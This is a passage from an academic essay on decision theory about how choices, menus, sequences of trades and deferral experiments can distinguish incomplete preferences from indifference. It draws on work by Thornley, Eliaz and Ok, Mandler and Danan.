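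Another interpretation is that the agent's ranking is vague. John Broome imagines holding the musical career fixed and lining up legal careers from worst to best. The line may include a zone where it is not true that the legal career is better than the musical one, or that it is worse. If the zone contains a single career, Broome calls it equally good. If it contains several, the claims that they are better or worse may be false, or they may be neither true nor false. Broome favours the second possibility because he thinks "better than" is vague. A tester could use his line to measure how wide an agent's zone is, but the agent's choices would look much the same on either account.

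In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used the test against the argument that an agent who always chooses must have complete preferences. He was criticising a common claim in AI safety, that advanced AI agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, and he pointed out that this requires completeness, which can't be assumed. An agent that has to choose may choose arbitrarily, and that doesn't show that it is indifferent. If it is indifferent between two options, making either one slightly better or worse will always give it a preference, whereas if it has a gap in its preferences, some of these changes will not.

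Thornley illustrates indifference with two pots of ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer it, and removing a dollar makes the agent prefer the other. He illustrates a gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and the return of the agent's long-lost wedding album. If the agent strictly prefers neither, adding a dollar to the egg might well not change that, in which case the agent has a gap.

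In a later comment he described how an observer could detect a gap by offering trades. Suppose we know the agent strictly prefers A plus a dollar to A. We let it choose between A and B, and it takes A. We then offer to exchange its A for B, and it accepts, so it seems to have no strict preference between them. Next we offer to exchange its B for A plus a dollar. An indifferent agent will accept, so an agent that refuses must have a gap.

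This makes the thought experiment a test one could run, but the order of the offers may matter. An agent that took A and then gave it up for B may have changed its mind in between, or it may like novelty. Repeating the sequence with B first would help. Making the offers on separate occasions would also help, because some agents let the options they have turned down constrain their later choices.

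### Checking the improvement

Thornley assumes that we know the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A. Savage had already conceded that his test begs the question to some extent, because the tester has to know what counts as a small bonus. Danan's version of the test for money assumes that more money is better.

That assumption is usually safe for dollar bills but not for flats. A tenant who dislikes cleaning may not want an extra room. If we offered her a+, the larger version of option a, against b and she kept b, we might infer a gap in her preferences when the extra room had only made option a worse for her. To check for this, we should also offer her a+ against a, in both directions and more than once, among the other trials. This control should use the complete options, because something welcome on its own may be unwelcome as part of a package.

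The control is also a choice, so a sceptic can ask whether an agent that takes a+ over a prefers a+ or is following another habit. If we know only an agent's choices, we can always redescribe the outcomes so that its behaviour fits some complete ranking. The test therefore needs at least one assumption about what the agent values.

### The dependence on transitivity

The proof that an improvement must break a tie also assumes part of transitivity, namely that if x ≻ y and y ∼ z, then x ≻ z. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), Raleigh argues that this assumption undermines the small-improvement argument as a case against completeness. Some versions of the argument don't mention the principle, but Raleigh shows that they still rely on it. Chang, for example, uses a rule that one can always substitute equally good items for each other in comparisons, which implies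 the principle.

His main point is that the argument also works in reverse. Suppose an agent has no strict preference between a and b, strictly prefers a+ to a, and doesn't strictly prefer a+ to b. If we assume transitivity, the agent cannot be indifferent between a and b, so completeness fails. If we instead assume completeness, the agent must be indifferent between a and b, so transitivity fails. The agent's preferences show only that completeness and transitivity cannot both hold, so anyone who concludes that completeness fails needs an independent reason to keep transitivity.

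If we assume that the two-score agent's preferences are transitive, the small improvement shows that they are incomplete. Under the choice-based definition they are complete by definition, so the same choices make them intransitive. Further choices between pairs of these three flats will not show that this description is wrong.

Raleigh doubts there is an easy argument for giving transitivity priority. The usual argument appeals to the risk of exploitation through trades, but it assumes completeness, so we can't use it to decide which requirement to give up. He also cites an empirical study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter, which suggests that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases of this kind. His own weak intuition is that transitivity is more central to rational choice.

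He is right that the test can't refute completeness by itself. But no utility function can represent an agent that shows this pattern, whichever requirement it violates, and sometimes we can use other evidence to work out which one it violates. For example, we know the two-score agent's rule and have already seen that it is transitive, so the agent's pattern must come from a gap in its preferences.

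When we don't know an agent's rule, it would help to compare its choices with those it makes in an obvious tie, such as Thornley's two pots. Suppose the agent always takes the larger pot after we add a dollar to one of them, but adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change how it chooses between the egg and the album. If its indifference were generally intransitive, we might expect the extra dollar to make no difference with the pots either. The result would rule out the simplest version of the intransitive explanation, but it would not prove that the egg and the album are unranked, because the agent's preferences might be intransitive only between very different things.

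One can also deny that a rational agent would have such preferences. According to Raleigh, Donald Regan argues that a person in one of these hard cases should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. If she settled on a ranking after getting more time or information, her earlier indecision was probably uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't fully explain why she ignores the improvement. A person whose best estimates of the careers' values were equal would still choose the one with the extra $1,000.

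### Improvements too small to notice

An agent may also fail to respond because it hasn't noticed the improvement. The tester can check for simple inattention fairly easily by asking the agent to say what each option contains, making the improvement more prominent, or seeing whether the agent chooses a+ over a.

A harder case is an agent that pays attention but can't detect small differences in value. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, argued that indifference need not be transitive for such an agent. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups that go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. This person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

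The usual model of this is a *semiorder*, in which the agent strictly prefers x to y only if the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than a fixed threshold (Dziewulski 2016, *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*). If the two utilities differ by no more than the threshold, we call the agent indifferent.

Such an agent can pass the control and still look as if it has a gap. Suppose a summing agent notices only differences of more than one point, and we replace b with a slightly larger flat, (2, 7). The totals are 8 for a, 9 for the new flat and 10 for a+. The agent prefers a+ to a because they differ by two points. It will swap the new flat for either a or a+, and back again, because those differences are only one point. Under the test, this pattern indicates a gap, but the agent has a definite total for every flat.

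Using larger improvements avoids this problem. If the agent can't tell a from b, the utilities of a and b differ by at most one threshold, so improving a by more than two thresholds must make it noticeably better than b. The two-score agent may remain undecided even after much larger improvements, depending on how much its scores conflict.

A better remedy is to improve both options. The agent is offered a+, which it strictly prefers to a, against b and, separately, b+, which it strictly prefers to b, against a. A threshold agent must strictly prefer the improved option in at least one of these pairs. If it doesn't prefer a+ to b, then the utility of a+ exceeds that of b by no more than the threshold. But b+ exceeds b by more than the threshold, so b+ has a higher utility than a+. Since a+ already exceeds a by more than the threshold, b+ does too, and the agent prefers b+ to a.

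In the example, improving (2, 7) to (3, 8) raises its total to 11, against 8 for a, so the agent takes it. The two-score agent has a gap between (7, 3) and (2, 6) and another between (3, 7) and (6, 2), so neither improvement settles its choice. Sweetening each option in turn also detects an agent whose slight preference for b went unnoticed in the swaps, because that agent will prefer b+ to a.

Dziewulski used the grocery purchases of 494 households to estimate how much larger a bundle must be for a household to notice the difference. The median was about 7% among the 396 households whose purchases were inconsistent with maximising a utility function. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding about perception, which suggests that the smallest noticeable increase is proportional to the amount already there.

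In Thornley's examples, a dollar is a tenth of a ten-dollar pot but a negligible fraction of the value of a Fabergé egg, which can sell for millions. The agent may ignore a dollar added to the egg for that reason alone. A tester could add something more substantial to the egg and also improve the album, perhaps by restoring missing photographs. The argument for sweetening both sides still works if each option has its own threshold, so Weber's law does not undermine it.

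The small-improvement test can fail if the smallest difference an agent can detect depends on which options it is comparing. An agent may easily see that an egg with $1,000 is better than the same egg alone, but find it much harder to detect a $1,000 difference between an egg and an album. When choosing between the two, this agent could ignore $1,000 added to either one, even though it has a complete underlying ranking. Larger additions would eventually sway it, but they would also sway many agents whose preferences have gaps.

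*Indecision Modeling (2020)* describes people who hesitate because neither option is good enough or because both are very attractive, so a tester should vary how good the options are overall. The paper also notes that researchers sometimes assume people are indecisive only when they can't distinguish the options. If that were true, every gap in preferences would be a threshold effect.

### Noisy choices

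So far, we have assumed that an agent always takes an option it strictly prefers. Real choices are less reliable, so a single choice of b over a+ may be a mistake. Repeated trials help, especially if the tester compares how often the agent takes a+ over b with how often it takes a+ over a.

Suppose that a noisy summing agent takes a flat with a two-point advantage only 60% of the time, and chooses evenly between flats with equal totals. Compare it with a two-score agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap:

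| Choice | Noisy summing agent | Two-score agent with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 50% | 50% |
| a+ over a | 60% | 100% |
| a+ over b | 60% | 50% |

A handful of trials with a+ and b won't distinguish 60% from 50%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 150 trials, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The control, which offers a+ against a, is much more informative because the noisy agent often fails to take a+, while the two-score agent always takes it.

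But noise doesn't always affect every pair equally. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that earlier models ignored how differentiated the options are and imposed a condition called strong transitivity. Under that condition, an agent that takes a over b half the time must take a+ over b at least as often as it takes a+ over a. The paper's own model lets differentiation vary from pair to pair. An agent might then almost always take a+ over a, because the flats are otherwise identical, but take a+ over b only 55% of the time, because those flats are so different. Its control would look like the two-score agent's.

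The tester can then try a range of sweeteners. If a and b are tied and the agent takes the more valuable option more than half the time, every improvement to a should raise a's share of the choices above 50%, and larger improvements should usually raise it further. The two-score agent that tosses a coin would stay at 50% until both scores had risen by four points, then jump to 100%. But an agent with a gap doesn't have to toss a fair coin. If a more eye-catching improvement makes it more likely to pick a+ arbitrarily, a+'s share will also rise gradually, and we can no longer tell from the choices between a+ and b whether the agent has a gap or a noisy preference.

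## What menus and sequences of trades reveal

An agent's choices from larger menus and in series of trades provide evidence that pairwise choices don't. They depend on several comparisons at once, and gaps in the agent's preferences affect them differently from ties. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) used choices from menus to dispute the common belief in economics that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They argued that an observer can work out where someone is indifferent and where they are undecided.

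### Two axioms about menus

Economists usually test choices from menus with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which Samuelson introduced for purchases and Arrow extended to all finite menus. Eliaz and Ok replaced it with a *weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority*. Each axiom gives a condition under which an agent must be willing to take an option x from a menu:

- **Revealed preference:** the agent would take some option y from this menu, and it would take x from at least one menu that includes y.
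- **Revealed non-inferiority:** for every option y that the agent would take from this menu, it would take x from at least one menu that includes y.

Suppose a menu contains x. Under the older axiom, x must be among the options chosen from that menu if x is chosen from some other menu containing at least one of those options. Eliaz and Ok's axiom applies only if there is such a menu for each of those options.

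With the flats a = (6, 2), a+ = (7, 3) and b = (2, 6) from before, the two-score agent would take either a or b from {a, b}, but only a+ or b from {a, a+, b}. This violates the axiom of revealed preference. Since the agent would take a when b is available, and would take b from the larger menu, the axiom requires it to be willing to take a from the larger menu too. It isn't, because a+ is better. The same choices satisfy the axiom of revealed non-inferiority, which would require this only if the agent would also take a from some menu containing a+, and it never does.

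The summing agent would take either a or b from {a, b}, but only a+ from {a, a+, b}. It never takes a or b when a+ is available, so it satisfies both axioms.

The two axioms correspond to different interpretations of a choice. Economists traditionally infer that the agent regards a chosen option as at least as good as everything else on the menu. Eliaz and Ok infer only that the agent does not regard it as inferior to any other option. Non-inferiority, unlike weak preference, need not be transitive.

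An agent can also break the axiom of revealed preference for reasons that have nothing to do with indecision. In *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, Schenone (2024) recalls Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who chooses chicken over steak tartare but orders the steak when frog legs are also on the menu. The diner takes the frog legs as a sign that the restaurant is good, so the steak is worth the risk. Schenone shows that the axiom combines two conditions. The first is that choices from pairs are transitive, and the second is that choices from larger menus agree with choices from pairs. The diner breaks the second condition, while the two-score agent meets it but breaks the first if we treat "would take either" as a tie.

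Eliaz and Ok's axiom separates these cases. The diner breaks it too, because the chicken was acceptable when the steak was available, so it should still be acceptable when the steak is the only dish chosen. An agent that breaks the older axiom but satisfies Eliaz and Ok's behaves as if its preferences were incomplete.

### Finding the gaps

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain the criterion that Eliaz and Ok use to identify pairs an agent can't rank. If an agent is indifferent between x and y, it should strictly prefer to y anything it strictly prefers to x, and anything worse than x should be worse than y. So if the agent has no strict preference between x and y, but some third option is better or worse than only one of them, the agent has a gap between x and y.

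In the small-improvement test, the third option is a+, which is better than a but not better than b. A flat with scores (1, 5) also exposes the gap, even though it isn't an improvement on a, because it is worse than b and unranked against a. A tester who can't find a suitable improvement can therefore look for a third option among the others on the market.

Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental*, states a similar criterion directly in terms of choices. Two options are *behaviourally indifferent* if, when one replaces the other on any menu, the agent accepts the replacement exactly when it would have accepted the original, and accepts the same other options as before. The two-score agent rejects a from the menu {a, a+} but accepts b from {b, a+}, so a and b are not behaviourally indifferent for it. The summing agent accepts only a+ from either menu.

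This criterion misses a gap when no third option reveals it. Suppose the only flats are a, b and a much worse one, d = (1, 1). Both agents would take a or b whenever either is available, and d only when it is the only option. They make the same choices from every menu, although the two-score agent has a gap between a and b. Eliaz and Ok's method would classify that agent as indifferent between a and b.

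Ribeiro proves that the method works this way in general. Eliaz and Ok call a ranking *regular* if, for every gap in it, some third option exposes that gap. For any transitive ranking, exactly one regular ranking has the same strict preferences, and it is the most complete of all the transitive rankings that do. It includes indifference between two options wherever transitivity allows. So when the method finds a gap, transitivity rules out indifference, but when it finds indifference, the agent may actually have a gap there.

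Numbers can also represent an agent's strict preferences exactly if no third option exposes a gap. For the three flats just described, we could assign 2 to a, 2 to b and 1 to d. These numbers would wrongly imply that the two-score agent regards a and b as equally good, but they would match its strict preferences exactly. Once a third option exposes a gap, no assignment of numbers can match them exactly. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one.

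### Two corrections

Eliaz and Ok's axiom doesn't always identify agents who choose maximal options. Lombardi (2010), in *What kind of preference maximization does the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority*, worked out what the axiom implies when an observer may have choices from only some menus. The axiom holds exactly when there is a dominance relation under which nothing on a menu dominates a chosen option and at least one chosen option dominates each rejected option. The older axiom is stricter because it requires every chosen option to dominate every rejected one. On {a, a+, b}, the two-score agent rejects a because a+ dominates it, although b does not dominate a.

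The dominance relation in Lombardi's result need not be transitive. Suppose we see someone take x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, but never see a choice from all three. These choices form a cycle, yet they satisfy both Eliaz and Ok's axiom and the older one. An observer needs the choice from {x, y, z} to rule out such a cycle.

In *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), the economists Mauricio Ribeiro and Gil Riella identify a different problem, which is that the axiom is too strong for some infinite menus. Suppose an agency offers b together with an endless series of flats, (5, 2), (5.5, 2), (5.75, 2) and so on, each closer to a location score of 6. The only maximal option is b, because every flat in the series is worse than the next. But the two-score agent would take (5, 2) if b were the only alternative, so Eliaz and Ok's axiom requires it to accept (5, 2)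 here as well. An agent that sensibly sticks to maximal options would therefore break the axiom.

Ribeiro's thesis replaces the axiom with two weaker conditions. First, an option is acceptable on a menu if it is acceptable when paired with each other option on that menu, including the options the agent rejects. Second, an agent that takes only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z} must take only x from {x, z}. An agent satisfies both conditions exactly when it chooses the maximal options under some transitive ranking. If there are finitely many options and we know the agent's choices from every menu, the two conditions are equivalent to the original axiom, so the example with three flats is unaffected.

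### Seeing only one pick

So far we have assumed that we know every option an agent would be willing to take, but usually we see only the one it took. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that economists have a separate tradition for each situation. Theorists who follow Marcel Richter assume they know the whole set of acceptable options, while those who follow Sydney Afriat work with one observed purchase from each of a limited number of budgets.

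Single picks reveal nothing without a further assumption, because an agent that is indifferent between all options might pick anything. Afriat's approach avoids this by assuming that people prefer more goods to fewer. Similarly, we can learn something from the agent's choices between flats if we already know that it prefers a+ to a. Suppose it takes a from {a, b} and, on another occasion, b from {a+, b}. If its preferences were complete, transitive and unchanging, and it took only optimal options, these picks would imply a ≽ a+, which is false.

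The other three combinations of picks are consistent with complete preferences. An agent that takes b both times, for instance, may like b best. A two-score agent that tosses a fair coin would therefore reveal its gap in only one of four such pairs of trials. The tester can repeat the trials, but someone who studies existing records often can't choose the menus. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that once we drop completeness, checking whether such records fit the maximisation of some preference becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. They also develop methods for records that contain only some of the options a person would have taken.

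### Agents that always settle a gap in the same way

Even unlimited observation won't reveal the gaps in an agent's preferences if the agent always settles them according to the same *completion*. A completion is a complete and transitive ranking that extends the agent's own and keeps all its strict preferences. A theorem by the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that every transitive ranking has one.

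When there are finitely many options, we can extend the agent's preferences to a complete ranking step by step. Take an unranked pair, x and y, and place x above y. By transitivity, anything at least as good as x must now go above anything that y is at least as good as. This can't reverse an existing strict preference. Suppose the agent strictly prefers u to v, but the new step places v above u. Then v ≽ x and y ≽ u. Since u ≽ v, transitivity gives y ≽ x, which is impossible because x and y were unranked. We can repeat the step until no unranked pairs remain. For infinitely many options, the proof relies on the axiom of choice.

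The two-score agent's ranking has many completions. One ranks flats by their total score, since a flat that is better on both scores has a higher total. Another ranks them by location and uses size only to break ties. If the agent always follows the second, it takes a over b, a+ over b and a+ over a, and it satisfies the axiom of revealed preference on every menu. It also never goes against its preferences, because an optimal option under a completion is maximal under the original ranking. Consistent choices are therefore poor evidence that an agent has compared every pair of options.

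An agent that settles each pair separately may choose in a cycle, taking a+ over a, a over b, and b over a+. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that a consumer with transitive but incomplete preferences may behave this way when she has to choose. An economist can describe her choices with a complete but intransitive preference, as that paper does, or try to describe the incomplete preference behind them.

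A completion may also change which options an agent is willing to take. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, ask which complete ranking leads to choices that differ least from those of a given incomplete ranking. They prove that the nearest one is always a completion. For the three flats, we can count the options that the two-score agent would accept and a completion would reject, or the reverse. There are no disagreements on {a, a+}, and the other menus give these results:

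| Completion | From {a, b} | From {a+, b} | From {a, a+, b} | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a+ and b tie above a | b | a+ or b | a+ or b | 1 |
| a+ is above a and b, which tie | a or b | a+ | a+ | 2 |
| No ties, with a+ above a | One flat | One flat | One flat | 3 |

The summing agent's ranking is in the second row, so it is not the closest approximation. Even under the closest one, a is not an acceptable choice from {a, b}.

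Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't guarantee that a completion will have other properties an economist might want. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) studies when an incomplete ranking has a *convex* completion, roughly one in which a mixture of two bundles of goods is never worse than both of them. If we have independent reason to think that an agent's preferences would be convex if complete, some choices could count against completeness even though a completion that isn't convex would explain them.

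### Random choices

An agent that faces the same menu many times may pick different options, and an observer can treat every option it sometimes picks as acceptable. Ok and Tserenjigmid use this idea to classify random choices by their possible causes. Choices are consistent with indifference if the options the agent sometimes picks are exactly the optimal ones on every menu under some complete and transitive ranking. They are consistent with a lack of strict preference if those options are exactly the maximal ones on every menu under some transitive ranking that may be incomplete.

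Suppose the two-score agent tosses a fair coin whenever two flats remain acceptable. It splits its choices evenly between a and b on {a, b}, and between a+ and b on both {a+, b} and {a, a+, b}. It always takes a+ from {a, a+}. One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples has this pattern. The pattern is consistent with a lack of strict preference but not with indifference, because indifference would require b to tie with both a and a+, while a+ is better than a.

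They also consider experimentation, where an agent has a complete ranking but occasionally tries something worse. On this account, the agent takes better options at least as often as worse ones, and an even split between two options means they tie. That doesn't explain the coin-tossing agent either, because b would again have to tie with both a and a+.

Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that passing one of these tests is necessary for an explanation to be right, but not sufficient. Their tests for indifference and lack of strict preference depend only on whether the agent ever takes an option, not on how often. In one of their examples, someone takes x over y 99% of the time. This is consistent with indifference, but it seems more likely that the person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. The noisy summing agent, which takes a+ over a only 60% of the time, would also count as indifferent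 between them.

An agent can also pass the test for a lack of strict preference without having any gaps. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that several standard models of random choice do so, including one where the agent adds a random amount to each option's utility and takes the option with the highest total. Changing tastes can have the same effect. A tenant might give location weight w and size weight 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1 and changes from day to day. Each day she takes the flat with the highest weighted score. She always takes a+ over a, but she takes a over b only when w is above 1/2, and a+ over b only when w is above 3/8. Over many days she will take a from {a, b}, b from {a+, b}, and every other option that the two-score agent would accept.

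On any single day, though, her preferences are complete. If a tester offered her several choices that day, her picks would all fit one ranking, while the coin-tossing agent might choose a over b and then b over a+ within minutes.

### How trades can make an agent worse off

Trades provide another kind of evidence because each one changes what the agent has when the next offer comes. Suppose the two-score agent has a+ and we offer it b in exchange. It may accept, since it doesn't prefer a+ to b. We then offer it a in exchange for b, and it may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with a, which is worse than a+ on both scores, although it never swapped an option for one it liked less. The summing agent would have refused the first offer, because a+ has a higher total than b.

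Trades between tied options can't have this result. If an agent has transitive preferences and regards each option it receives as exactly as good as the one it gave up, it must regard the last option as exactly as good as the first. Mandler (2009) uses this contrast in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* to define indifference and incompleteness in terms of an agent's strict preferences.

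A sequence of trades is harmful if the agent ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) calls an agent indifferent between two options when trading one for the other can never make a harmless sequence harmful. If the agent prefers neither option but such a trade can make a harmless sequence harmful, it has a gap between them. For the two-score agent, a single trade from a+ to b is harmless. Adding a trade from b to a makes the sequence harmful, so the agent has a gap between a and b.

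Mandler shows that two options are indifferent by this test exactly when the same options are better than each and the same options are worse than each. To see why, suppose a harmless sequence starts with z and ends with b, and we add a trade from b to a. The longer sequence is harmful only if the agent prefers z to a. Since the original sequence was harmless, the agent did not prefer z to b. So an extra trade at the end can cause harm only if some option is better than a but not better than b. Similarly, an extra trade at the beginning can cause harm only if some option is worse than one of the two but not worse than the other.

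On this definition, indifference is very rare and gaps are common. If flats came in every possible combination of scores, the two-score agent would never be indifferent between two different flats, because for any unranked pair, some third flat would be better than only one of them. Classical economics implies that indifference should be rare, yet people often have no strict preference between two options. Mandler thinks this definition solves that puzzle.

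### Can one-shot choices separate gaps from ties?

Mandler also claims that indifference and incompleteness cannot be told apart by behaviour in one-shot choices, which are choices that no later trade can follow. This is compatible with Eliaz and Ok's claim that an observer can identify both from choices, although the two claims seem to conflict. The maximal options on a menu depend only on the agent's strict preferences, so it doesn't matter whether those options are tied or unranked.

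Two rankings with the same strict preferences therefore lead to the same choices from every menu. In the example with a, b and the poor flat d, one ranking can have a gap between a and b while the other has a tie. Both are transitive, and no choice from a menu can tell us which is correct. With a, a+ and b, replacing the two-score agent's gaps with ties would also leave its choices unchanged, but the new ranking would not be transitive. (Mandler has argued that agents may have to give up either completeness or transitivity, which bears on whether rationality requires both.)

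Menus, then, reveal the pattern of an agent's strict preferences. Eliaz and Ok infer gaps in preference from this pattern by assuming that preferences are transitive and that the agent is indifferent between two options unless comparison with a third shows otherwise. Transitivity can fail. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of both incompleteness and intransitivity in the same data, and notes that nobody has yet adapted the standard models of risk and uncertainty to allow for both.

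Mandler's definition uses the same pattern of strict preferences as Eliaz and Ok's, so it classifies every pair the same way. Trades give the agent a reason to care about the classification, because it can trade freely between options that tie but may need to be careful with options it can't rank. An observer may be able to see this caution in the agent's behaviour.

### Keeping what one has

An agent can protect itself by giving up an option only for one that is strictly better. The two-score agent would then keep a+ when we offer it b. If it started with b, it would keep b when we offer it a or a+. Every trade it makes is an improvement, so if its preferences are transitive, no sequence of trades can leave it worse off.

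People often stick with what they have. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler 2004) contrasts two explanations. Behavioural economists usually say that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler objects that this treats one person as several agents, so we can no longer test many claims about their preferences or say whether their decisions make them better off. The other explanation is that people's preferences are incomplete. Sticking with the status quo can then be in their interest without any change in their preferences, and there is no reason to expect them to stop.

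The two-score agent keeps a when offered b and keeps b when offered a+, but it trades a for a+. A summing agent that didn't bother to trade between equally good flats would also keep a when offered b, but it would trade b for a+. A fixed cost of moving doesn't explain the difference, because trading either a or b for a+ raises the total by two points. But a summing agent might accept one trade and refuse the other if moving across town costs more than moving within a building, so the tester should keep the costs equal. Even then, we can't tell from the trades alone whether the agent has stable preferences with gaps or likes a flat more once it owns it.

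This precaution can also make an agent miss a better option. Suppose a landlord offers an excellent flat, (7, 7), only to people who already live in b. An agent in flat a that refuses to move to b will never get the excellent flat, although it would strictly prefer it to a. To get it, the agent would have to plan ahead and make an exception.

### Remembering what one has turned down

An agent that remembers its past options can follow a less restrictive policy. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the claim that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility must follow strategies that are worse than others available to them. An agent with preference gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The two-score agent could still trade a+ for b, but it would then refuse to trade b for a, because it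 has turned down a+ and prefers a+ to a. If giving up an option counts as turning it down, an agent following this policy will never end up with something worse than an option it once had.

In a comment on his essay, Thornley said that the agent's preferences would look complete to someone who saw only its decisions, but only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options. For every pair of options with a gap between them, it must have turned down something that it strictly prefers to one of the two. He added that this could take a very long time or never happen.

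Before then, the trades from the small-improvement test can still reveal that the agent's preferences are incomplete. An agent that has traded a for b may keep b when we offer a+, since b is not worse than anything it has turned down.

Once the agent has turned down a+, it will always refuse a. It may keep trading b for a+ and back, so someone who started watching at this point would conclude that a+ and b tie and that a is worse than both. That is a complete ranking, even though the agent still has a gap between a+ and b. The gap could show up again if a flat slightly better than a+, say (7.5, 3.5), became available. An agent that was indifferent between a+ and b would trade b for the new flat, but the two-score agent might keep b.

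The order of the offers therefore matters. If the agent first trades a for a+, and then a+ for b, it will refuse to trade b for a. These choices are consistent with complete preferences, and the agent's policy has prevented it from choosing a over b, which would have helped to reveal the gap. To avoid this, we should compare a and b before offering a+, or start each trial with an agent that has not yet refused anything.

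The policy also needs an exception for cases where every available option is worse than one the agent turned down. Suppose the agent turns down a+ to keep b, b burns down, and the only flat left is a. Taken literally, the policy forbids taking a, since the agent prefers a+, and also forbids having no flat, which is worse still. But the agent has to do one or the other. If the exception lets it take the best remaining option, it will move into a, and an observer who knows about the fire should not treat this as evidence that it was indifferent between a and b.

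## Experiments in which people may defer or choose several options

In the tests described so far, the agent takes something from every menu, so the observer has to infer whether it was undecided. Experiments on people can test for indecision more directly by letting them postpone a choice, accept several options or answer "I don't know". How many people do so depends partly on the consequences. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) compares earlier studies. In the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues let subjects answer "I do not know", but the experimenter then chose for them, and only about 10% showed indecision. In 2015, Cubitt and colleagues let people say they were unsure if they also gave a best guess, which determined their payment. Saying they were unsure did not reduce their payment, and 87% did so at least once.

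### Paying to keep a choice open

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, proposes to detect indecision by letting people postpone their choices. He assumes that someone is undecided between x and y exactly when she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either option now.

Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested this in two sessions a week apart. Each choice was between a sure sum of money and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Subjects could commit to one of them at once or keep both open until the second session, and committing earned them slightly more money. As in Savage's test, the bonus should lead anyone who is indifferent to commit, since she loses nothing by doing so. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a subject as undecided if she gave up the bonus to wait.

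*Are preferences incomplete?*, an early version of this work, reports that two-thirds of the subjects whose choices fitted the theory showed some incompleteness. Incompleteness averaged about 17% on the experimenters' measure and was not significantly related to how risky the lottery was. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) again concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

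Without a bonus for choosing now, indifferent people might wait and look undecided, while a large bonus would lead undecided people to commit. Even when the bonus is well chosen, someone whose present preferences are complete may give it up and wait. She may prefer the sure sum today but suspect that she will feel differently next week, once she knows whether her car needs repairs.

Danan's assumption can also fail in the other direction. The two-score agent has a gap in its preferences between flats a and b, but it knows both scores of each flat, so it has nothing left to find out and no reason to pay for more time. Paying to wait is better evidence of what Sen calls a tentative gap than of an assertive one, which further thought would not remove.

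### Forced and free choices of headsets

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues asked whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose. At the University of St Andrews, they showed subjects all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from a randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset they had chosen.

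In the first experiment, winners also received £7, minus £1 if they had deferred at that menu or £4 if they switched from the headset they had originally picked. The corresponding amounts in the second experiment were £8, 50p and £6. The deferral fee could hide mild indecision, since a slightly unsure subject might pick a headset to avoid it. The switching fee could lead subjects to defer for reasons that had little to do with gaps in their preferences. A subject could expect to save money by deferring if she thought her chance of switching was above one in four in the first experiment, or above one in twelve in the second.

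About a third of the free-choice group deferred at least once, and these people deferred at nearly half of their menus. When deferrals are ignored, 71% of the free-choice group satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference, compared with 57% of the forced group. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments.

Some of this difference is automatic, because people who choose less often have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated random choices from the menus at which each subject had picked something, and subtracted the simulations' success rate from the subjects'. This left 61% for the free group and 57% for the forced group. The correction is severe, because it subtracts the full success rate of random choosers even though most subjects weren't choosing at random. But it shows that the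 raw difference of 14 points overstates the effect.

A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecision was involved. The researchers compared the most decisive third of subjects with the least decisive third. These are the shares that satisfied the axiom:

| | Decisive people | Indecisive people |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 70% | 47% |
| Free choice | 72% | 78% |

Having to choose made a large difference to indecisive people but almost none to decisive ones. One weakness is that subjects filled in the questionnaire at the end, so those who had struggled with forced choices may have rated themselves as less decisive.

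People can also defer for reasons other than difficulty in comparing options. In the first experiment, subjects who deferred could try out the headsets before their final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. But subjects deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new. A bigger problem is that 58 people in the first experiment deferred at menus with only one headset, where they had nothing to compare. The researchers excluded them, which left 86 in the free group, and report that including them would have strengthened the main results.

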